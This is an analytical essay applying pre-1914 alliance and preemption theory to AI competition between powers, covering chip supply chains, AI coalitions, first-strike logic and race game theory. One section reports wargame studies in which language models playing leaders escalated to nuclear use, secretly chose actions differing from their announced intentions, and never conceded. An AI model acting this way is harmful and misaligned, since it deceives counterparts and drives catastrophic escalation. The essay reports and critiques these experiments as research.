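Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that Tierney had misread them, and that they had tried to explain why European wars spread across the continent, not why the wars began. Their reply is mostly fair, since their case studies examine how far states committed themselves to their allies. But their original article also says that a nation marching to war "inexorably drags" its allies along, which makes Tierney's reading understandable.

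The two questions are also harder to separate than the reply implies. Benson (2013) describes how a state that expects help from an ally may become more willing to escalate a dispute. If Zagare is right that Austria-Hungary would probably have backed down without German support, the alliance helped start the local war as well as spread it.

The crises of 1912 and 1913 contradict Waltz's claim that no state can restrain an ally of similar strength. But restraining an ally strains the alliance, and the strain can grow each time. France disappointed Russia in 1909, Russia disappointed France in 1911, and Germany then disappointed Austria-Hungary twice. By 1914 the German and French governments both feared that another refusal might lose them an ally they could not replace.

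Gartzke and Lupu (2012) argue in *Trading on Preconceptions* that the powers with the most to lose economically tried to repair their alliances by strengthening their commitments to less economically integrated partners in the east. Decisions about war then passed to these partners, which had weaker economic reasons to avoid it and were the most likely to fight.

### What the terms of an alliance change

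Two world wars are too few cases to show what alliances usually do, so political scientists have compared thousands of pairs of states over two centuries. The results depend heavily on what the allies promised. Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, argues that potential attackers can judge from alliances who is likely to intervene. A promise to defend the target makes an attack less likely, while a promise to help the attacker or stay neutral makes one more likely.

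Jesse Johnson and Leeds later examined defence agreements worldwide from 1816 to 2001. States with such agreements were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others, according to *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011).

How closely allies work together also seems to matter. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) reports on a study by Leeds and others covering 1816 to 2000. A state whose alliance required a high level of peacetime military coordination was 23% less likely to become the target of a militarized dispute than one whose alliance required little. A militarized dispute is any threat, display or use of force between states, and most are far smaller than wars.

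Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers disagree, contending that defensive alliances provoke conflict. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* re-analyses the data from both sides of this debate and finds evidence that each is right about some cases. Alliances seem to provoke conflict only when the potential opponents have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and to deter it when they have such a history. *Alliances and War*, a course text, runs a simpler test on similar treaty data and finds no significant effect in either direction.

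All these results are hard to interpret. Governments often seek allies because they already expect trouble, so an alliance can appear to cause a conflict that would have happened anyway.

The record of defence pacts is also a poor guide to July 1914. Germany's 1879 treaty with Austria-Hungary was defensive, but the Kaiser's promise covered a war that Austria-Hungary meant to start. In Leeds's terms, that promise was closer to one to help an attacker.

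Most of these studies also measure how often disputes begin, whereas chain-ganging concerns how far they spread. An alliance could make disputes rarer and still make general wars more common. For example, if it cut the number of disputes by 23% but doubled the chance that each became a general war, there would be about 54% more general wars.

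## What would bind AI powers to one another's conflicts

The great powers of 1914 depended on their allies' armies, whereas AI powers depend on partners mainly for advanced chips, the machines that make them, and land and electricity for data centres. An AI power might fight to keep a partner it could not do without, which is how Germany saw Austria-Hungary.

There is very little research on whether AI powers could be drawn into one another's conflicts. Scholars have written a good deal about chain-ganging, in which a state follows an ally into war because its own security depends on that ally, and about chip supplies. But they have hardly connected the two, so applying the old theory to AI is mostly inference. The theory suggests that the danger is greatest when an AI power could not keep up with its rivals without a partner and would struggle to restrain that partner.

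### Taiwan

Taiwan comes closest to being indispensable. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's leading chips, most of them on the island, and its newer factories in Arizona could not quickly replace the island's output.

Even so, the United States would not necessarily fall behind China if it lost Taiwan's factories. In a December 2025 analysis of China's AI chip deficit, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecast that Huawei would make about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If a war cut Nvidia's production by 90%, it would still make two and a half times as much as Huawei, and the two would be level only if Nvidia lost 96%. American companies would also keep the chips already in their data centres. These comparisons hold if the war left Huawei's output unchanged and China did not capture the factories in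 working order. Captured factories would be hard to run without foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals.

A war to save the chip factories might destroy them. Suppose war with China would do the United States 100 units of harm, and American help would raise the factories' chance of surviving from 10% to 40%. For that 30-point gain, the chips alone would justify fighting only if they were worth more than about 333 units. The chips therefore give the United States a strong reason to deter an invasion but a weaker one to join a war that has already begun. It might still fight for other reasons, such as keeping its allies' confidence.

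No treaty obliges the United States to defend Taiwan. Their defence treaty ended in 1980, and the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for arms sales but does not commit the United States to fight. But the United States has defence treaties with Japan and the Philippines, and a war over Taiwan could easily involve the bases that American forces use in both countries. AI raises the stakes of such a war, but the alliances that would spread it long predate competition over AI.

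American governments can restrain Taiwan to some extent, because it relies on American weapons. In December 2003 President George W. Bush, sitting beside China's premier, publicly criticized Taiwan's president for seeming to want to change the island's status. Taiwan still held a referendum, but with milder wording. But restraining a partner helps only if the partner's own recklessness would cause the war. A war over Taiwan would more likely begin with a Chinese decision to invade, and American pressure on Taiwan could not rule that out.

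### Other suppliers and foreign data centres

Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reports that Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, told the Financial Times that chip designers, the machines that make the chips and the ports that ship them can all be in different countries. The tightest bottleneck is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, where only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* says that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining power.

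Losing ASML would hurt more slowly than losing Taiwan, because machines already in factories would keep working as long as engineers could service them. A rival could seize the company only by invading a NATO member, which the United States has already promised to defend. A Dutch refusal to sell is easier to imagine, but the United States and the Netherlands have some leverage over each other. ASML needs American parts and customers, and the Netherlands, under American pressure, has kept the company's best machines out of China.

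South Korea is a closer parallel to 1914. Its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the United States has committed by treaty to help defend it. China's only defence treaty is with North Korea, a country it has often struggled to control. A Korean war could therefore involve both leading AI powers through formal alliances, although China's reasons for supporting North Korea have nothing to do with AI.

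Data centres abroad might also make a country's promise to defend their hosts more believable. American troops in West Germany had this effect during the Cold War, because a Soviet invasion would have killed Americans at once. We can only guess whether the prospect of an attack on American-owned servers would have a similar effect. Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but the United States was already at war with Iran, so the strikes can't show whether losing a data centre would draw it into a war.

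No single host country is indispensable today. By Everlyn and colleagues' estimates, even if American companies owned every data centre in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, losing them all would remove only a fifth of the combined capacity of those regions and the United States.

The host country may have more to fear. The Emirates and Bahrain were attacked in a war that the United States and Israel started. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A government under such pressure could cancel a project, and the United States could withhold the chips, so each has a way to restrain the other.

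### The American and Chinese coalitions

The hub would be part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), it had 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI. The European Union joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan attended the founding only as a guest, but Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* now counts it as part of the group. Bean also reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

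The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no promise of mutual defence. Its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect sensitive technologies and invest in one another's industries, but they do not commit to any particular action. By contrast, the Franco-Russian military convention of 1892 specified how many soldiers each country would send against Germany.

On 15 November 2026 ten members went a little further by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Helberg said they agreed to treat the security of critical technologies and infrastructure as a shared responsibility. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that the infrastructure includes ports, energy systems, communications and digital platforms.

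That language would seem to cover an attack on a Gulf data centre or a Japanese port, so a government could cite the declaration to justify helping the victim. But it could meet its responsibility by sending engineers instead of soldiers. The signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding export rules, and 观察者网 reports that some EU members fear losing control of their own technology policy. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of a proposed $250 million American fund for Pax Silica the US government had provided.

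China's coalition has even less to do with defence. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries agreed to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists its aims as international cooperation and global governance. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that founding members include Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and that analysts regard WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) reports that the conference that launched it also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training. None of the best-known members makes advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so China's AI industry could manage without any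 of these countries.

Kazakhstan belongs to both coalitions. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, 2026) and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Italy set a precedent in 1902, when it secretly promised France neutrality while still allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary. Kazakhstan may not be able to stay in both coalitions for long. *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) suggests that its double membership could have consequences, and cites a Reuters report that the State Department had drafted a letter warning 35 signatories.

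### How decisive leaders think a lead would be

In Christensen and Snyder's account, the expectation of a quick, decisive war tightened alliances. By inference, the nearest equivalent in AI is leaders' belief about how decisive a lead would be. If a few months' lead could bring decisive capability, states would have to commit early to protecting their partners and suppliers. If states that fall behind can catch up, or if, as Fearon argues, nuclear weapons keep them safe anyway, they can wait and leave that protection to others.

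The parallel with 1914 is imperfect because an ally with decisive AI capability could dominate its friends as easily as its enemies. France could welcome a Russian victory over Germany without expecting Russia to dominate France the following year. Leaders who took the risk of domination by an ally seriously might refuse to help one that was too far ahead, or demand a share of its AI first.

American policy puts great weight on being ahead in AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that Donald Trump, in his foreword to the July 2025 AI Action Plan, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. But the plan does not mention AGI, and Dean Ball, who worked on it, told TIME that most people in the administration probably thought talk of an intelligence explosion was overblown. That was more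 than a year before METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so officials may have changed their minds since.

Documents meant for several governments express less urgency, and none of the three discussed here treats AI as a contest that one side is about to win permanently. The Pax Silica signatories describe AI as a force for "long-term prosperity" and discuss minerals, factories and investment. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published that November, calls the risks global and says that no state, company or international organization can manage them alone. Xi Jinping presented WAICO at its launch as an answer to the needs of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

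Governments with such views can be expected to make loose commitments and leave much of the burden to others, and the vague terms of both coalitions are consistent with this. The evidence is weak, because governments write declarations for the public and may believe something else in private. They can also make commitments outside formal agreements, as Germany did in July 1914 with its most dangerous promise to Austria-Hungary.

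*Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific* (Richey 2020) also predicts free-riding, based on a study of conventional war in Asia. It applies Christensen and Snyder's theory to America's allies in the region. Rivalry between the United States and China will make it harder for these allies to avoid choosing a side, but Richey expects them to pass the buck more often than they chain-gang, because defence has the advantage there. The article is not about AI, and its prediction could change if states believed that a lead in AI would be decisive.

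### Leaving the front-runner to someone else

The optimists expect the other states to join together against one that pulls ahead. If their commitments are loose, each rival may instead wait for another to act, which game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one of n rivals could stop the front-runner, perhaps by sabotage, but would lose c by doing so. If nobody acts, each rival loses a larger amount, L. They all decide at the same time, without consulting one another.

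Each would rather leave the job to someone else, but would rather do it than have nobody do it. If the rivals are identical and behave alike, each acts with a probability p that makes acting and waiting equally costly:

1. A rival that acts pays c.
2. A rival that waits loses L only if none of the other n − 1 rivals acts, so its expected loss is L(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.
3. Setting the two equal gives 1 − p = (c/L)^(1/(n − 1)).
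4. The chance that none of the n rivals acts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals (c/L)^(n/(n − 1)).

If acting costs a tenth as much as letting the front-runner win, so that c/L = 0.1, the results are:

| Rivals | Chance that each one acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% | 21% | 76% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 22% | 72% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 23% | 70% |

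Adding rivals makes it more likely that nobody acts, but at this cost the chance stays below 10%. At a higher cost, the chance is much greater. If c/L = 0.5, it is 25% with two rivals and 42% with five.

When rivals lose little by attacking, too many attacks are more likely than none. With five rivals and c/L = 0.1, two or more would attack in 72% of cases, though one attack would have been enough. The front-runner might mistake several separate acts of sabotage for a joint assault and respond as if it were one.

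The model leaves out most diplomacy. Real rivals can talk, share the burden of acting, or wait to see whether someone else has acted. They also differ in strength. If the United States pulled ahead, everyone would expect China to act, because it has the most to lose and the best means. If only one rival can act, there is no volunteer's dilemma. But sabotage takes fewer resources than building advanced AI, so countries such as Russia might count as rivals even though they are not AI powers.

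The model also assumes that one attack is decisive, while real sabotage might cause a delay of only a few months. The front-runner does nothing in the model, but a real one could threaten its rivals or buy them off separately. The probabilities make more sense as each government's uncertainty about what the others will do, since governments do not choose at random.

### Whether shared supply chains restrain states

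Supply ties may prevent more wars than they spread. Gartzke and Lupu point out that in the decades before 1914, crises among Europe's closely integrated economies generally ended peacefully, while crises among the less integrated states of eastern Europe regularly turned violent. They suggest that Europe might have avoided the world war if the eastern economies had been as closely integrated, or if the other powers had been less committed there.

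The economies that make AI chips resemble the integrated part of Europe. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all trade heavily with both the United States and China, and a war between the two would ruin much of that trade. These suppliers also have some power to restrain a reckless partner. For example, a Dutch or Japanese government that feared a war might threaten to stop selling equipment. This is an inference from the European case, and no supplier has yet tried it in a crisis between AI powers.

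Trade restrains a rival only while the rival expects it to continue. Dale Copeland has argued that states may fight when they expect to lose trade they depend on. In a war game that TIME describes, the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. The ruling reflects the designers' assumptions, but it is plausible, because if China already cannot buy chips from Taiwan, it loses less if an invasion shuts down the factories there.

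Pax Silica could weaken the restraint on the American side, since it aims partly to make members less dependent on China for rare earths and other critical minerals. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, objects that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and make companies lose markets. China has an obvious interest in making this complaint, but such losses also make a break between the two countries unattractive. A United States that no longer needed Chinese minerals would be harder for China to coerce, but it would also have less to lose from a war with China.

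## Shrinking time to decide and the fear of being struck first

Trade, allies and the fear of losses restrain a government only if it has time to think about them. In the last days of July 1914, several governments believed that a single day's delay could lose them the war. Pessimists about a multipolar AI world worry that fast technology would bring that pressure back, so that leaders who wanted peace would attack because they expected to be attacked.

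### The advantage of mobilizing first in 1914

Most soldiers of 1914 were reservists living at home. A country had to call them up, equip them and carry them to the frontier by rail before it could fight, so one that started early might attack before its enemy had assembled. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed. Moltke had another reason to hurry, because his army had to pass through the Belgian railway junction at Liège and could take the tunnels and bridges there intact only by surprise.

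Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argues that these fears rested on a mistaken faith in attack. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger, but many officers believed the new technology favoured attack. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, tried to prove this mathematically. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets than the defenders each minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. Foch's calculation leaves out that the defenders are shooting from cover at men in the open. Van Evera thinks that leaders who understood the strength of defence could have let the other side mobilize first.

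A head start helps only if the enemy is slow to notice it. In 1912 Austria-Hungary had secretly mobilized troops in Galicia, next to Russia, and Russian intelligence had missed it. Russian leaders were determined not to be surprised again. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, also seems to have believed that Russia could keep its own general mobilization quiet, but on the morning it began, the German ambassador came to the foreign ministry with one of the red posters that announced it.

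Marc Trachtenberg, in his essay for Jervis and colleagues, doubts the popular story that military timetables forced leaders into war. He argues that Russia's attempt to hide its early preparations shows that its leaders knew the danger. Van Evera treats the same secrecy as evidence that they saw an advantage in moving first. Both can be right, since a government may take a step it knows is dangerous because waiting looks worse.

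Trachtenberg also cites research showing that faith in a quick victory was weaker at the top of the German army than historians once thought. Moltke predicted in 1905 that a war with France would be a "long and tedious struggle", and some of his staff concluded that Germany could not encircle the French army as its plan required. This counts against the idea that a cult of the offensive had blinded everyone. The time pressure would remain, though, because a general who doubts that he can win has even more reason to avoid delay.

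Trachtenberg partly agrees with the popular story on one point, that military measures left too little time to negotiate a settlement. Bethmann Hollweg thought Russia was bluffing until he learned on 29 July that it was mobilizing against Austria-Hungary. At three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. By 31 July Grey was willing to tell France and Russia that Britain would stand aside if they refused a reasonable German offer. Russia's general mobilization ended these efforts before they could succeed. But Bethmann Hollweg had become interested in a settlement only because Russia's earlier preparations made war look likely.

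### When fear of attack makes attacking the better choice

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how two sides that both prefer peace can frighten each other into war. He called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose a government loses *a* if it strikes first, *b* if its rival does, and nothing if neither attacks. If it puts the chance of its rival attacking at *p*, waiting means an average loss of *p* × *b*, so striking first is the better choice once *p* exceeds *a*/*b*. If the government would lose 100 by being struck and 40 by striking first, it should strike first only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to attack. If a new weapon reduces the loss from striking first to 10, any chance above 10% is enough.

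Fear spreads because the rival can make the same calculation. Suppose each government thinks there is a 15% chance that the other is reckless and will attack whatever happens, a 30% chance that it is nervous and will attack if it puts the risk of being attacked above 10%, and a 55% chance that it is calm, with a threshold of 40%. A nervous government will attack, because the 15% risk from a reckless rival is already above its threshold. That raises the total chance of an attack to 45%, so a calm government will attack too. If the chance of recklessness were only 5%, even a nervous government would wait.

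Second-strike capability works by raising *a*. If the victim could retaliate so heavily that striking first meant a loss of 95, a government would have to be more than 95% sure of being attacked before striking first made sense.

Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* points out that a first-strike advantage must also be large before it rules out a deal. In the earlier dispute over land worth 100, with even odds and war costs of 20 each, either state would accept any share above 30. If the side that strikes first wins 60% of the time, each can expect 40 from attacking first, and a 50–50 split still satisfies both. A deal becomes impossible only if striking first raises the chance of winning above 70%. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of acceptable deals, which leaves less room for misjudgment.

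Preemptive wars are very rare. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) classed only three of 67 interstate wars since 1816 as preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even the First World War is a doubtful case, since Copeland and others consider it preventive. Preemptive wars are rare partly because the side that strikes first usually gets the blame. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, had good evidence that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, but she refused to strike first because she feared losing American support.

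Van Evera's *Causes of War* lists seven wars since 1740, including all three of Reiter's. He agrees that mutual fear of surprise attack seldom arises, but his list is longer because he also counts indirect effects. For example, a state afraid of provoking a first strike may hide its strength and grievances, and its rival may then enter a war it would have avoided had it known about them.

Support is uneven for the broader claim that war is more likely when attack is easier than defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) calls the European evidence "decidedly mixed". The long peace between major powers since nuclear weapons arrived supports the claim, and so does the fact that neighbours fight far more often than distant states.

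Only three of 67 wars began because one side feared being struck first, which is a good reason to doubt that AI powers would go to war out of fear alone. But the count comes from a period when striking first rarely disarmed the victim, and it would be a poor guide if AI made a disarming strike more likely to succeed.

### What AI would speed up

AI could shorten the warning a state gets before a rival gains decisive capability, the time an attack takes, or the time leaders have to respond. The evidence that it is doing so differs greatly among the three.

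The case that AI shrinks the time to decide is strongest for warning time. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-defined tasks had doubled. At that pace, a year's gains would take six months. Rivals might get even less warning, because AI progress is hard to observe from outside.

Even so, six months is much longer than governments had in July 1914. A government could use that time to consult its allies, send inspectors or negotiate. A shorter warning gives it more reason to consider a preventive attack, but no reason to fear that it is about to be attacked itself. The two dangers would arise together only if progress became so fast that an ordinary lead could become decisive within days, and METR's study found nothing close to that.

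AI makes less difference to the speed of an attack. An intercontinental missile already reaches its target in about half an hour, and software cannot make it fly much faster. Cyberattacks take effect in seconds once the attacker is inside, so AI can shorten only the preparation, which it also makes cheaper. Victims may never see this preparation. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. A government that suspected this might assume the worst, as Russia did after missing the Austrian mobilization of 1912.

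But a surprise attack on a rival's data centres would not disable its missiles or submarines, so the rival could usually still hit back, and striking first would remain very dangerous. The threshold for striking first would fall sharply only if AI could disable nuclear weapons or the systems that carry launch orders, which Fearon thinks is very unlikely.

Governments partly control how fast they make decisions, unlike how fast a missile arrives. If one country lets machines choose targets or answer attacks within seconds, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, which is a security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time in a crisis. They also fear that leaders would face vast streams of AI-generated data, some of it planted by an enemy or a third party. Then even a crisis as long as the one in July 1914 could leave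 less time to think about each decision. These arguments are plausible, but no crisis between great powers has yet tested them.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Experiments can at least show how current AI systems behave when asked to play national leaders. In an early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries over a series of turns. All five models escalated at times, often unpredictably, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

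Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer contests between three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the players led two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

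In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and intended for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each level, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
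| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 was much more likely to use nuclear weapons when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games with no stated deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. In one game with a deadline, it held back for most of the crisis, then ordered a large nuclear strike on the nineteenth turn, one turn before the deadline. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it threatened. Payne concludes that a model that looks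 restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another.

These results are alarming, but several features of the games made escalation likely:

- **Scoring.** The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model could therefore win by using nuclear weapons, however much destruction it caused.
- **Instructions.** Payne found preventive reasoning in every game about a rising and a declining power. But the scenario told the models that the opportunity "may not come again", so it partly supplied the motive.
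- **Characters.** The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk.
- **Deadlines.** A deadline fixed when the game would end and did not give the models less time to think. It therefore tested desperation more than haste. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change.

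Another reason for doubt is that the games don't match history. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several severe crises. Payne suggests that the models lack the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962, though he notes that the record is short and that a worse crisis might have ended differently. Real leaders and their families would also have to live with the consequences, and advisers, allies and generals can object to a leader's decision.

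Twenty-one games are too few to estimate rates precisely, and newer models have replaced all three. There seems to be no published replication yet. The games are more useful as a warning about AI advisers than as a forecast of what governments would do. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but militaries already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. An adviser that never suggests a concession, or that changes its advice sharply when someone mentions a deadline, could do harm even if a person made every decision.

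### Human control of nuclear launch

The United States, Britain and France promised in a joint 2022 paper to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control such decisions, one of the few points about military AI on which their two countries agree.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would keep to such a rule. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker would still have had to send the final order. But a weaker state that was falling behind, and feared that its leaders would not survive a first strike, might be tempted to make retaliation fully automatic.

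Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less control over them. A threat is easier to defy when a leader might lose their nerve and not carry it out. If governments come to believe that automation adds credibility, they will have a reason to break the pledge openly, since a secret system would deter nobody. They might also break it in secret for other reasons, and outsiders would struggle to find out because the evidence would be in the software and procedures of a state's most closely guarded forces.

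Even a government that honoured the pledge could leave its leaders little real control. A president might give the order personally after an AI system had identified the attack, estimated its size and listed the possible responses. With only a few minutes to decide, the president might be unable to check any of this.

A false alarm in September 1983 shows how a sceptical person can help. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had reason to distrust the system because he had been told it was new. An officer who had seen an AI system give the right answer a thousand times might find it harder to overrule.

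### Whether AI could give leaders more time

Better analysis might have caught the 1983 mistake before it reached Petrov. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI could help monitor arms agreements and might be less prone than people to the emotions and errors that distort judgment in a crisis. It could also do in minutes work that takes a staff days, leaving leaders more of the available time to deliberate. Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings in 1962, by Payne's count. A government with only an afternoon to decide would need its facts much sooner.

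But more accurate warnings do not always make mistaken attacks less likely. Suppose a government goes through 1,000 tense moments, and in ten of them its rival is about to attack. Its warning system detects all ten but also raises 50 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 17%. If AI cuts the false alarms to five, that chance rises to about 67%.

The effect depends on the government's threshold for striking first. With a threshold of 10%, it would act on every alarm from either system, so AI would reduce its mistaken attacks from 50 to five. With a threshold of 40%, it would ignore the unreliable system's alarms but act on the better one's, so its mistaken attacks would rise from none to five. It would also strike ahead of ten real attacks, which could be worth the risk if striking first protected it.

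AI advice has its own weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues note that systems trained partly on human data can inherit human biases, and that enemies can manipulate these systems with carefully chosen inputs. AI abilities also develop unevenly, so a system that is excellent at interpreting satellite images may still misread a frightened opponent's signals. Payne, whom they cite, suggests that a machine programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

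Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, gives a government more time to decide than a perfect warning system would, because the government can wait to see whether the missiles are real. AI could help by finding weaknesses in the government's nuclear forces before an enemy did, but the government would have to fix them before the crisis began.

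## What formal models and war games of an AI race have found

Sabotage, alliances, haste and fear of decline could all affect governments at once, and they might strengthen or offset one another. Researchers study such combinations with formal models and war games. In a formal model, they specify the players, their choices and how much they value each outcome, then work out what rational players would do. In a war game, people play governments or companies and make the decisions themselves. The main formal models of an AI race have only two players, so they describe a bipolar race better than a multipolar one.

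### How one payoff changes the problem

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing toward AGI and holding back to develop it carefully. The first number in each cell is the American payoff, and the second is the Chinese payoff.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **United States races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. The United States does better by racing either way, and China faces the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back.

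Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 7, perhaps because a country in a hurry is more likely to lose control of its AI. The United States then does better to hold back if China holds back, but it should still race if China races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because holding back is each side's best choice only if it expects the other to do the same.

The two games have different policy implications. In the prisoner's dilemma, convincing the United States that China will hold back doesn't help, because the United States gains by racing anyway. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty that reduced a lone racer's payoff by more than 1. Inspections would help only if they detected cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

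In the trust dilemma, reassurance may be enough to prevent a race. The United States does better by holding back if it thinks China is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. At exactly two-thirds, holding back and racing have the same expected payoff of 5. A secret crash programme or a speech promising dominance could start a race that neither country wanted.

### Racing when AGI is distant and when it is near

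The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives payoffs of this kind from four quantities. Exactly one of two countries develops AGI and gets A, while the other gets a smaller amount, B. The two have even chances of being first if they choose the same pace, but a careful country facing a hasty one has only a chance x. If either country hurries, both lose c, which covers the harm from misuse of AGI, loss of control over it and instability between great powers.

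With A = 10, B = 2, x = 25% and c = 1, these rules produce the prisoner's dilemma in the table. For example, a country that races alone gets 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7.

Racing against a careful rival brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 here, and a loss of c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 2 and a trust dilemma when it is above 2. A smaller prize, like a greater danger, makes a trust dilemma more likely. If Fearon is right that AGI would give little power over a nuclear-armed rival, coming second might be worth 7 instead of 2. The gain from racing would then be only 0.75, and a shared loss of just 1 would be enough to make holding back the better choice if the rival did the same.

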